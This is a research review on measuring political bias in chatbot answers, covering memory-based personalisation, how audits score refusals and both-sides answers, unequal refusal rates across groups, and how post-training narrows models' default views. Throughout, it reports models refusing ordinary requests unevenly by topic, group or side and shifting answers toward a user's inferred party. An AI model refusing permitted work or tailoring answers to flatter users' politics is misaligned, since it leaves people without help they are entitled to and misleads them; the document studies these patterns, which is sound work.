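Users rarely state their party when they start a conversation, but a chatbot may already have information about them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT infers demographic information and retains users' opinions through its memory and custom instructions. If that information affects political answers, two people who type the same neutral question can get different default answers, and an audit that uses a blank account would not show what either of them sees.

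The largest study of election answers, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), put 573 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Each question had 22 versions, some beginning with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports more than 16 million responses in total.

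To compare so many free-text answers, Cen and colleagues used a separate model to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. For two embeddings **u** and **v**, the cosine distance is

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖).

The measure is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. All the analysed models gave somewhat different answers to askers with different identities. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 generally the least. Some of the difference is noise, since answers also varied on plain facts about the election process and from day to day at temperature 0.

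GPT-4o's answers varied most with the asker's party. Its answers to an unnamed asker were slightly closer to those it gave Republicans than to those it gave Democrats. This is some evidence against the idea that models treat the default asker as a Democrat, but it doesn't refute it, because cosine distance measures how much two answers differ, not which way they lean. A change of emphasis or order can count as much as a change of position.

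For example, when asked about the healthcare debate before 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began its answer to a Democrat with the Democratic aims of wider access and affordability. It began its answer to a Republican with Republican priorities, including a smaller role for government and more consumer choice. In both answers, it described the Affordable Care Act as disputed and did not tell the user what to think.

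Cen and colleagues queried the models through developers' interfaces, although most people use chatbots. At the time, chatbots limited the number of questions and offered no easy way to turn off personalisation based on past chats. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) has since studied real accounts. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, the Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

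A browser extension sent the same kinds of questions from each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without access to the memory setting.

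ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so some difference between answers with and without memory would appear by chance. The researchers therefore compared that difference to the difference between two answers without memory. The difference between answers with and without memory was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

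The change was mostly in emphasis, with no substantial difference in sources or tone. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. That user's answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, so one person's answer can change a lot even when the average change is small.

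These preliminary figures are far smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel produced. The two studies use different scales, but there are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect in real accounts. Someone's chat history may contain only faint political clues or none, and a question about where a candidate stands leaves less room for opinion than many Pew questions. The comparison may also miss part of the effect, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

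### Reporting a range of askers

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the asker's identity and report how the results change. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues likewise want audits to report a model's baseline stance along with how far and in which direction it moves. Audits should still include the default prompt, which represents an asker who reveals nothing except an interest in survey questions.

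The other askers should resemble people who use the model. Describing the asker as a "conservative Republican" helps show how far a model's answers can move, but many users reveal their politics less directly. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gives an AI agent short memories about its user that vary in how openly they signal politics. Some name a party, while others give the user's job as college professor or real estate broker, occupations that lean strongly towards opposite parties in the US. Another says only that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. If the houseplant changed the answers as much as the occupation did, the occupation's effect would have little to do with politics.

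An audit should also publish a separate score for each kind of asker. If *w*ᵢ is the share of users of kind *i* and *s*ᵢ is the model's average answer to them, the average over all users is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Suppose that 30% of the people who ask GPT-5.5 about abortion have revealed strongly liberal views, 30% have revealed strongly conservative ones and the rest have revealed nothing. With Timoneda's figures, the average is 0.3 × 8.40 + 0.3 × 4.82 + 0.4 × 6.79, or about 6.7. That is close to the default of 6.79, even though answers average well above it for the liberal users and well below it for the conservative ones, who together make up 60% of the total. Outside auditors don't know the real shares, but given a separate score for each group, anyone who knows the shares can calculate the average.

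## Refusals and balanced answers

Most of the scores described so far require a model to take a position, but many current models usually don't take one on contested questions. In Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers, while the other five systems declined in 76% to 100%. A researcher who ignores the answers that take no position learns only how a model leans on the questions where it took one.

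### Five kinds of non-answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether the law should make guns harder to buy. The model can avoid taking a side, or appear to, in five ways:

- An outright refusal declines the question, as in "I can't help with that."
- A disclaimer followed by an answer opens with something like "As an AI, I don't have opinions" and then gives one anyway.
- A neutral option is a listed answer such as "neither agree nor disagree".
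- A both-sides answer gives arguments for and against without choosing between them.
- A rejected premise disputes the question itself, for example by saying that the law it mentions doesn't exist.

Refusals are hard to distinguish from moderate positions. Timoneda counts a plain list of arguments for both sides as a refusal, but counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a moderate position because the model endorses the balance as its own view. Neutral answer options are ambiguous too. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites research on human respondents in which middle options made answers harder to interpret, and concludes that offering "maybe" is no substitute for letting a model decline.

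A refusal doesn't show that a model is ignorant of a view or agrees with the opposite one. Refusing to write a speech for gun control, for example, doesn't show that a model supports gun rights. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote yes or no in 48 Swiss referendums. When given only a short official summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in German but 54% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Gemini is very unlikely to understand Swiss ballots better in Romansh, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference. A both-sides answer is some evidence of knowledge, because the model has to describe each view. As with a poor persona, a recognition question can help show whether a model that refuses can't or won't express a view.

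### How the instruments treat them

Barmettler also gave 72 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. The table compares how that study and several others handled non-answers.

| Instrument | Outright refusal | Both-sides answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Left out of the score, rate reported separately | Not available as an option |
| Political Compass Test, with the usual prompts | Forced into a choice | Forced into a choice |
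| Smartvote (Barmettler) | Coded as the neutral midpoint | Coded as the neutral midpoint |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Left out | Counted as a refusal, then left out |
| IssueBench | Separate outcome | Coded as neutral |
| Timoneda | Separate outcome | Counted as a refusal |

The same list of arguments about gun laws would therefore be neutral in IssueBench and a refusal in Timoneda's study.

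How refusals are treated matters more when models refuse often. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applied a classification like IssueBench's to texts about issues in the 2026 Swedish election, and 1,301 of 146,350 texts (0.9%) were refusals. With so few refusals, any way of treating them gives nearly the same result.

Coding refusals as neutral can make a model that refuses often look moderate when it isn't. In Timoneda's study, DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position in about a quarter of its abortion answers. Those answers averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and up to 8.21 for other groups, on a 0-to-10 scale where 10 is the most permissive. Scoring every refusal as 5 makes DeepSeek look like a centrist. Barmettler's study also scored refusals at the midpoint, but this was less risky because it first excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions.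 The remaining models stayed to the left of the average member of parliament whatever value replaced the missing answers.

Refusing and adding the other side's arguments are also separate behaviors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured both when users asked for help with one side of an issue. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8%, but each added unrequested opposing perspectives in 37% of cases. A single "neutrality" score would not distinguish between the two behaviors.

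### What dropping refusals does to a result

Suppose a model receives 100 political questions. It gives 45 left-leaning answers and 15 right-leaning ones, and it refuses the other 40. If a researcher drops the refusals, 45 of the remaining 60 answers lean left, or 75%. But the model might have answered all 40 refused questions from the right, which would make the left share 45%, or all of them from the left, which would make it 85%. In general, with *L* left-leaning answers, *R* right-leaning ones and *N* refusals,

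*L* / (*L* + *R* + *N*) ≤ left share ≤ (*L* + *N*) / (*L* + *R* + *N*).

The gap between the two limits equals the refusal rate, so here it is 40 percentage points. Asking the same questions again won't narrow the gap if the model keeps refusing.

Dropping refusals doesn't bias the measured lean if they are unrelated to the side the model would have taken. Suppose a model forced to answer 100 questions would lean left on 60 and right on 40. If it refuses 40% of each group, 36 left-leaning and 24 right-leaning answers remain, and the left share is still 60%. But if it refuses 15 of the 60 and 25 of the 40, that leaves 45 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning answers. The left share rises to 75% only because the model refuses more often when it would have leaned right. Refusals that depend on the topic cause the same problem when the model's lean differs between topics.

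Refusals often depend on the topic or the political side. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate opinion about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. Timoneda found that Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35%) but refused 97% of the time with everyone else.

Sometimes the range of possible results is narrow enough to support a conclusion despite the refusals. Mistral Large voted yes in 17% of Barmettler's referendums when asked in German and in 82% of those it answered in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting all those refusals as no votes would put the Romansh yes rate at about 48%, and counting them all as yes votes would put it at about 90%. Even 48% is far above 17%, so the language changed Mistral's votes.

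Timoneda calculated similar limits for how far answers shift towards the user's side with each step on a five-step scale of user politics. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 0.79 points, with worst-case limits of 0.32 and 1.08, so its answers shift towards the user's side whatever it would have said in the few cases it refused. Claude refused 92% of the time, so its estimate of 0.30 has limits of −2.55 and 2.59, and even the direction of the shift is unknown.

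### Unequal refusals

A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing more often to answer questions about one of them. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested whether common measures of bias would detect this. They asked small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. In a second set of prompts, they asked the models what to do in decisions such as housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses, and all the confirmed refusals came from Llama.

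| Prompts | Llama's refusals, Americans | Llama's refusals, North Koreans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about a situation | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Decisions | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 1.76 |

Many auditors delete refusals before scoring responses. Kashif and colleagues included them and applied seven measures: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None of these identified the gap in refusals. The judges that could tell responses apart mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. On the first set of prompts, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. The gap did grow when measured with one word list, HurtLex, but only because the list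 contains "can", which matched every "I can't".

Scoring one response at a time can't reveal this gap, because it is a difference between the two groups. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores, with disclaimers as a third category. Disclaimers followed a different pattern from refusals. In the first set, 28 of 160 scored answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

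Punctuation can also distort refusal counts. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe in "can't". A filter that matched only straight apostrophes missed them, and the ratio fell from 1.76 to 1.15.

The study shows that the blind spot exists but doesn't measure how common it is. Only one small model refused, and prompts about North Koreans may have triggered caution about sanctions rather than a bias against the nationality.

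Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested larger models with requests that models should refuse, such as one for a blog post claiming that some group is unworthy of education. They inserted 41 groups into 800 templates to make 32,800 prompts, which they sent to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans, and less often when it was men, women, Americans, Canadians or French people. However, GPT-4o's differences by gender were not significant.

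Here a refusal protects the group, whereas Llama's refusals withheld an answer to a question about how to treat someone. So a high refusal rate for a group doesn't by itself show whether the model treats that group better or worse. Partial refusals, in which the model complies but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning, were also hard to classify. Two human annotators agreed on only 49% of them, compared with 97% of full refusals.

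### One-sided refusals and rejected premises

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) compares responses in pairs, so it can detect a refusal that affects only one side. The researchers wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law, for example by bombing an apartment building in another. Each scenario appears twice, the second time with the countries swapped. The model is asked to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or defend the aggressor or the target. Seven open-weight models each received 600 pairs about countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, and 200 control pairs about fictional countries or countries without recent conflicts.

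A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rates how differently the model treats the two countries in its language, portrayal of severity, arguments, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. Each dimension scores 0 to 3, so a pair's total ranges from 0 to 15. Refusing or rejecting the premise counts as unequal treatment only if the model does it for just one of the countries.

All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control countries, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The table shows how five of the models scored on the 600 main pairs, first on all pairs and then with two kinds of pair left out.

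| Model | All pairs | No refusals | No rejected premises | One-sided full refusals | One-sided rejected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 3.79 | 3.11 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 3.8% | 1.0% |

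Much of the unevenness in the two Qwen models comes from whether they accept the scenario. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score partly because it often refuses both versions. Without its refusals, it scores about the same as Gemma, which almost never refuses. Refusing both versions is even-handed, but it doesn't help a lawyer who wants either analysis.

A model may reject a premise because it knows the history of a conflict and finds the swapped version implausible, not because it prefers one country. Two further experiments support this explanation. Telling the models to accept the stated facts lowered the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the training data, raised the scores of MiniMax and the larger Qwen model. But 56 of the 260 one-sided rejections disputed a country's status instead of the events, and a model that objects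 because it doesn't regard one party as a state is taking a political position.

### Rules that ask for neutrality

Developers and governments now ask for some of this reticence. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Timoneda, the political section of the December 2025 version has the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". The model should therefore discuss a topic such as abortion without promoting a view, which favours a both-sides answer over a refusal. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones.

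In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order allows partisan judgments that the user prompts, so it mainly concerns what a model says by default, not whether the model can express a view when asked. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these principles into government contracts.

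Neutrality remains hard to define. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize companies' own tests for not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "bias". Timoneda says that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's 2025 post on even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### Is abstention a default?

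If developers train a model not to take sides, its default may be to abstain. In that case, no hidden opinion lies behind each refusal, and the limits calculated above estimate something that doesn't exist. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model described the policy neutrally and gave similarly balanced replies to the other political prompts. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced choice, which rules out the balanced answer a model would otherwise give.

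Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling first whether a language model avoids taking a stance, and then which way it leans. Across 105 political statements, ChatGPT 3.5 avoided a clear stance 92.55% of the time and the small Llama 3.2 1B did so 55.02% of the time. When they did take a stance, both models' positions fell between those of versions the researchers had fine-tuned to be liberal and conservative.

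These are small or old models, and forced choice can't explain every lean. In *The Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 was free to give both sides, as Gemini usually did, but it mostly gave only left-leaning arguments.

An answer can also lean to one side without stating an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* checks for several signs of this, including loaded wording, hedges attached to only one side and missing arguments. An answer that covers both sides also has to put one first. In Timoneda's study, Gemma abstained in all 900 of its final answers on abortion but was less neutral earlier in the same conversations. Its replies to the first three statements in which strongly liberal users explained their views averaged 6.04, 6.54 and 7.03, where 5 means no lean.

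Stray and colleagues collected 200 questions, mostly from Reddit, on 20 divisive issues. They had 7,434 Americans from both sides rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows approval for an answer that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write, with one short paragraph for each side.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
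|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more. The study doesn't show how much of that gap comes from openly stated opinions and how much from the choice of arguments. But the last row shows that a two-sided answer can win nearly equal approval, so a lean isn't inevitable. Equal approval doesn't prove that an answer is accurate, though. Some people also don't want balance, such as the participant who objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

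A model can be fair on every issue it treats as contested and still reveal a worldview through the issues it treats as settled. In Timoneda's study, models often stated the scientific consensus on climate change as fact, which is reasonable. But in IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini treated abortion as a two-sided question and gender-inclusive language as a settled one.

A report should therefore count abstention as a result, though not as proof of neutrality. The invented model with 100 questions has a default of 45% left-leaning answers, 15% right-leaning answers and 40% refusals, and a report should give all three figures, preferably by topic. If some of the 40 turn out to be both-sides answers, people who disagree about the issue should rate those separately because, unlike refusals, they contain arguments that can be checked for a lean.

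## How training sets the default and affects other views

Santurkar and colleagues found that some post-trained models answer less like the public than base models do, as did Lopez-Sola and colleagues. But developers combine many datasets and goals in post-training, so these comparisons can't show which part changed the default. They also don't show whether a model with a new default can still handle the views it no longer expresses. Dierking and colleagues studied both questions by training models towards one side of a disagreement and measuring default, steerability and recognition during training.

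### Training a model towards one side

CDEval, the set of everyday dilemmas they used, has 2,953 questions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite ends, or *poles*, of one of six dimensions.

| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority and share decisions | Accept hierarchy and defer to leaders |
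| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Seek structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Value cooperation and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Honour past and present commitments | Persist and save for the future |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment through social norms | Enjoy life freely |

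Neither pole is the correct answer, so a model that can follow only one of them fails some reasonable users.

Each training run pushed a model towards one pole of one dimension, which gives twelve runs for each combination of model and method. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536. The test set included every question about work and family, so a model could apply its new default to those topics only by generalising from others.

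At intervals during training, they measured the model's default with a neutral prompt and its steerability by instructing it to follow a stated principle "without exception". A question counted as steerable only if the model succeeded for both poles. The recognition test used the same rule, so a model that guessed would pass each test 25% of the time.

All the training was multiple choice. To check whether the effects extended to written answers, the researchers also removed the options and asked for a few sentences of prose. GPT-5.6 Luna rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced.

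### How a small preference becomes a large one

RLHF and DPO both aim for the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. If training finds that optimum, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*).

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength β is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker. With only two answers, the formula reduces to

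new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap).

Suppose a model starts with even odds between two views, and one earns 0.5 more reward. At strength 1, the odds become e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, and the favoured view gets 62% of the answers. With the same reward gap, it gets 88% at strength 4 and 99.3% at strength 10. The starting point matters too. If the favoured view started at 10%, it would reach 45% at strength 4 and 94% at strength 10.

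The same arithmetic can turn a majority view among the people who give feedback into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. For the high pole of power distance, the typical reward gap was 0.42 with unanimous labels, 0.23 with a 75–25 split and 0.01 with a 55–45 split. If the model started at even odds, training at strength 10 with these gaps would give the favoured pole 98.5%, 91% and 52.5%. In the actual RLHF runs at the highest strength, 1,000, the trained pole received 92% with unanimous labels, 93% with the 75–25 split and 70% with the 55–45 split.

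The formula applies to each prompt separately, and none of the training prompts told the model to follow the opposing principle. In theory, a model could therefore change its answers to neutral questions and still follow the opposing principle when told to, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### The default changes first

With supervised fine-tuning, all three models were choosing the trained pole on nearly every test question well before the end of their first pass through the data, even when the starting model leaned the other way. Llama finished at 100% on new questions from familiar topics and 99% on both work and family.

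Steerability took longer to disappear. The table shows averages for Llama over the twelve runs. In the free-form columns, a score of 7 means the prose fully supported the trained pole by default, or the opposing pole when the prompt asked for it.

| Training updates | Steerable questions | Free-form default | Free-form, told to take the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
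| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, even when told to follow the opposite principle. When they wrote prose, however, they still leaned towards the side they had been told to take. The multiple-choice score therefore greatly overstates how much training weakens the models' ability to write a paragraph from the opposite side when a user asks for one. The view they adopted by default shifted strongly in both formats.

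DPO most clearly separated the effect on the default from the effect on steerability. The default narrowed almost entirely to one view at every optimisation strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest strength and fell below 25% at the highest. A model can therefore have a firm default and still follow other views.

The RLHF results are less consistent. The trained pole's share of default answers rose from 52% at strength 5 to 69% at strength 20, and was between 86% and 96% at strengths of 50 and above. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster at higher strengths. But in prose, steerability depended on the length of training and, if anything, ended lower at low strengths (4.31 at strength 10, compared with 5.38 at strength 1,000). The multiple-choice figures for RLHF are also less reliable, because many of these models put little probability on either answer letter. At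 strength 10, the two letters together received only 13%. The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences between strengths may be chance.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Llama's recognition fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. Judging by the averages, nearly 90% of questions were "can't" failures at the end of training. On about 10%, the model recognised both poles but didn't follow both instructions, a "won't" failure.

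The models may still have understood the other view even though they failed the recognition test. They mostly gave the same answer whichever principle the prompt described, and their score of 11% was below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on hundreds of two-option questions where the same pole was always right could teach a model to ignore the rest of the prompt. Such a model would fail the test even if it could still explain the other view, and the free-form results suggest that the models often could.

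Recognition, as measured here, isn't necessary for steering either. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both poles on only 76%.

A second experiment weakens the link further. It repeated the supervised fine-tuning with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. The starting model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. Training towards one group raised that group's share of default answers to 93% and lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. But recognition rose from 13% to 33%, meaning the model got better at telling the two sides apart.

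### Restoring the other view

To test whether better recognition would restore steerability, the researchers trained the collapsed Llama models only to pick the action that matched a stated principle, with principles from both poles. On the test questions, recognition returned to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained pole 90% of the time. Average steerability in prose rose to 6.63, above the 6.28 before any training. On the political Pew questions, the same training raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, with a default of 90%.

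This is the study's most useful result for developers because it shows that a model can regain access to a view without adopting it. Some runs still failed, though, which the averages don't show. In one run, a model trained to favour past and present commitments kept its default on only 35% of questions. In another, only 21% of the repaired model's free-form answers were usable.

Dierking and colleagues caution that the repair doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may transfer to the other. Both tasks also require the model to choose an action that fits a principle in the prompt, and the repair may have taught the models to attend to that principle again. Both measures improved after a few updates, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge had survived.

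### Whose views reward models favour

The researchers in these experiments chose which side to reward, but in ordinary RLHF a reward model scores the answers, and it may favour some people's opinions without anyone intending it to.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on OpinionQA. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into an opinion distribution using the formula above, with equal starting probabilities and a strength of 1. On a question with two options, a score gap of 0.5 gives 62% and 38%. Elle then calculated each model's alignment scores with 60 groups of Americans.

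The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across the seven models (average rank correlation of 0.67). The models matched people from the South with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with strong political views worst. Telling a reward model which group to represent hardly helped, and most models matched the groups better without such a prompt.

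This differs from the liberal, well-educated lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's post-trained models, so it doesn't explain that lean. It may also be partly an artefact. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the conversion produces a nearly even distribution, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed best matches evenly divided groups. People with low incomes, who ranked well in Elle's test, are one of those groups. Comparing the results with a uniform guess would help to settle this. The reward models are also old, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

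Reward models get their preferences partly from human feedback and partly from the language models they are built on. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of language model affects the reward model's scores. In the study, ten reward models scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love".

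The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human preferences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's pair of reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

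The result is about single words, which are very different from opinions on gun laws. But it means that pre-training can influence the reweighting formula through both the starting probabilities π₀ and the reward *r*. Pushing harder towards the reward reduces only the influence through π₀.

### Which stage changes the answers

Supervised fine-tuning can set a default even when nobody designed the data to teach opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and replies). It tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics.

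Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The datasets differ in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test topics were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

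Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets and reported little further change. They attribute this to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and rarely in the side they took. The change was larger on one topic, climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

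Preference training can shift a default a long way, but the effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. Dierking and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides on immigration and marked the supportive one as preferred. With these pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. Because the answers in each pair always took opposing sides, the training signal was much clearer than in the standard datasets.

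Training data also affects when a model's answers become more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

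| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the written reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct model used a broader mix of sources. Both went through the same three kinds of training and ended with similar diversity, but nearly all of Think's drop in diversity came in the first stage. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the diversity.

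The loss of variety was even larger, 78%, when Think answered prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes many contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures track how varied the texts are and can't identify which perspectives are missing, so the figure isn't the share of viewpoints that disappeared. These answers still often contradicted one another, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or incoherence.

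### How far this applies to deployed models

Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their experiments describe deployed models. Each run repeated a few hundred questions about one value and, except in the runs with simulated disagreement, always favored the same side. Developers train models on many tasks, some of which probably require the model to adopt a role or argue for a given side, and this would help preserve steerability. GPT-4o-mini, for example, usually wrote one-sided texts when IssueBench prompts called for them, even though it had a default stance on most issues.

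The best evidence from released models points to a real but much smaller loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to adapt to examples in the prompt, for instance by predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons, so a general decline in the ability to use examples doesn't explain the loss.

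Some of the drops were small. When the models predicted individuals' World Values Survey answers, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, Qwen's from 41.1% to 40.6% and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. Learning from examples is also different from obeying an explicit instruction to take a side. These results support the direction of Dierking and colleagues' finding, but not a fall from 88% to nearly zero.

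There is also some evidence on which training stage matters in a deployed system. Google DeepMind took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared the results with the finished products. The two sets of models behaved much alike on tests of unsafe replies, needless refusals and cheating. The tests didn't cover political or cultural opinions, and the team limits its conclusion to Gemini. If opinions follow the same pattern, the supervised fine-tuning examples would be the first place to look for the source of Gemini's default.

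### Choosing the mix of views

A developer could train more gently to avoid default collapse, but would lose some of the benefits of training too. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each view should appear and adding a penalty for missing it. If *p*(*s*) is the share of answers that express view *s* under ordinary reward optimisation and *q*(*s*) is the target share, the best compromise is proportional to

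*p*(*s*)^(1 − α) × *q*(*s*)^α, where α = β / (β + η).

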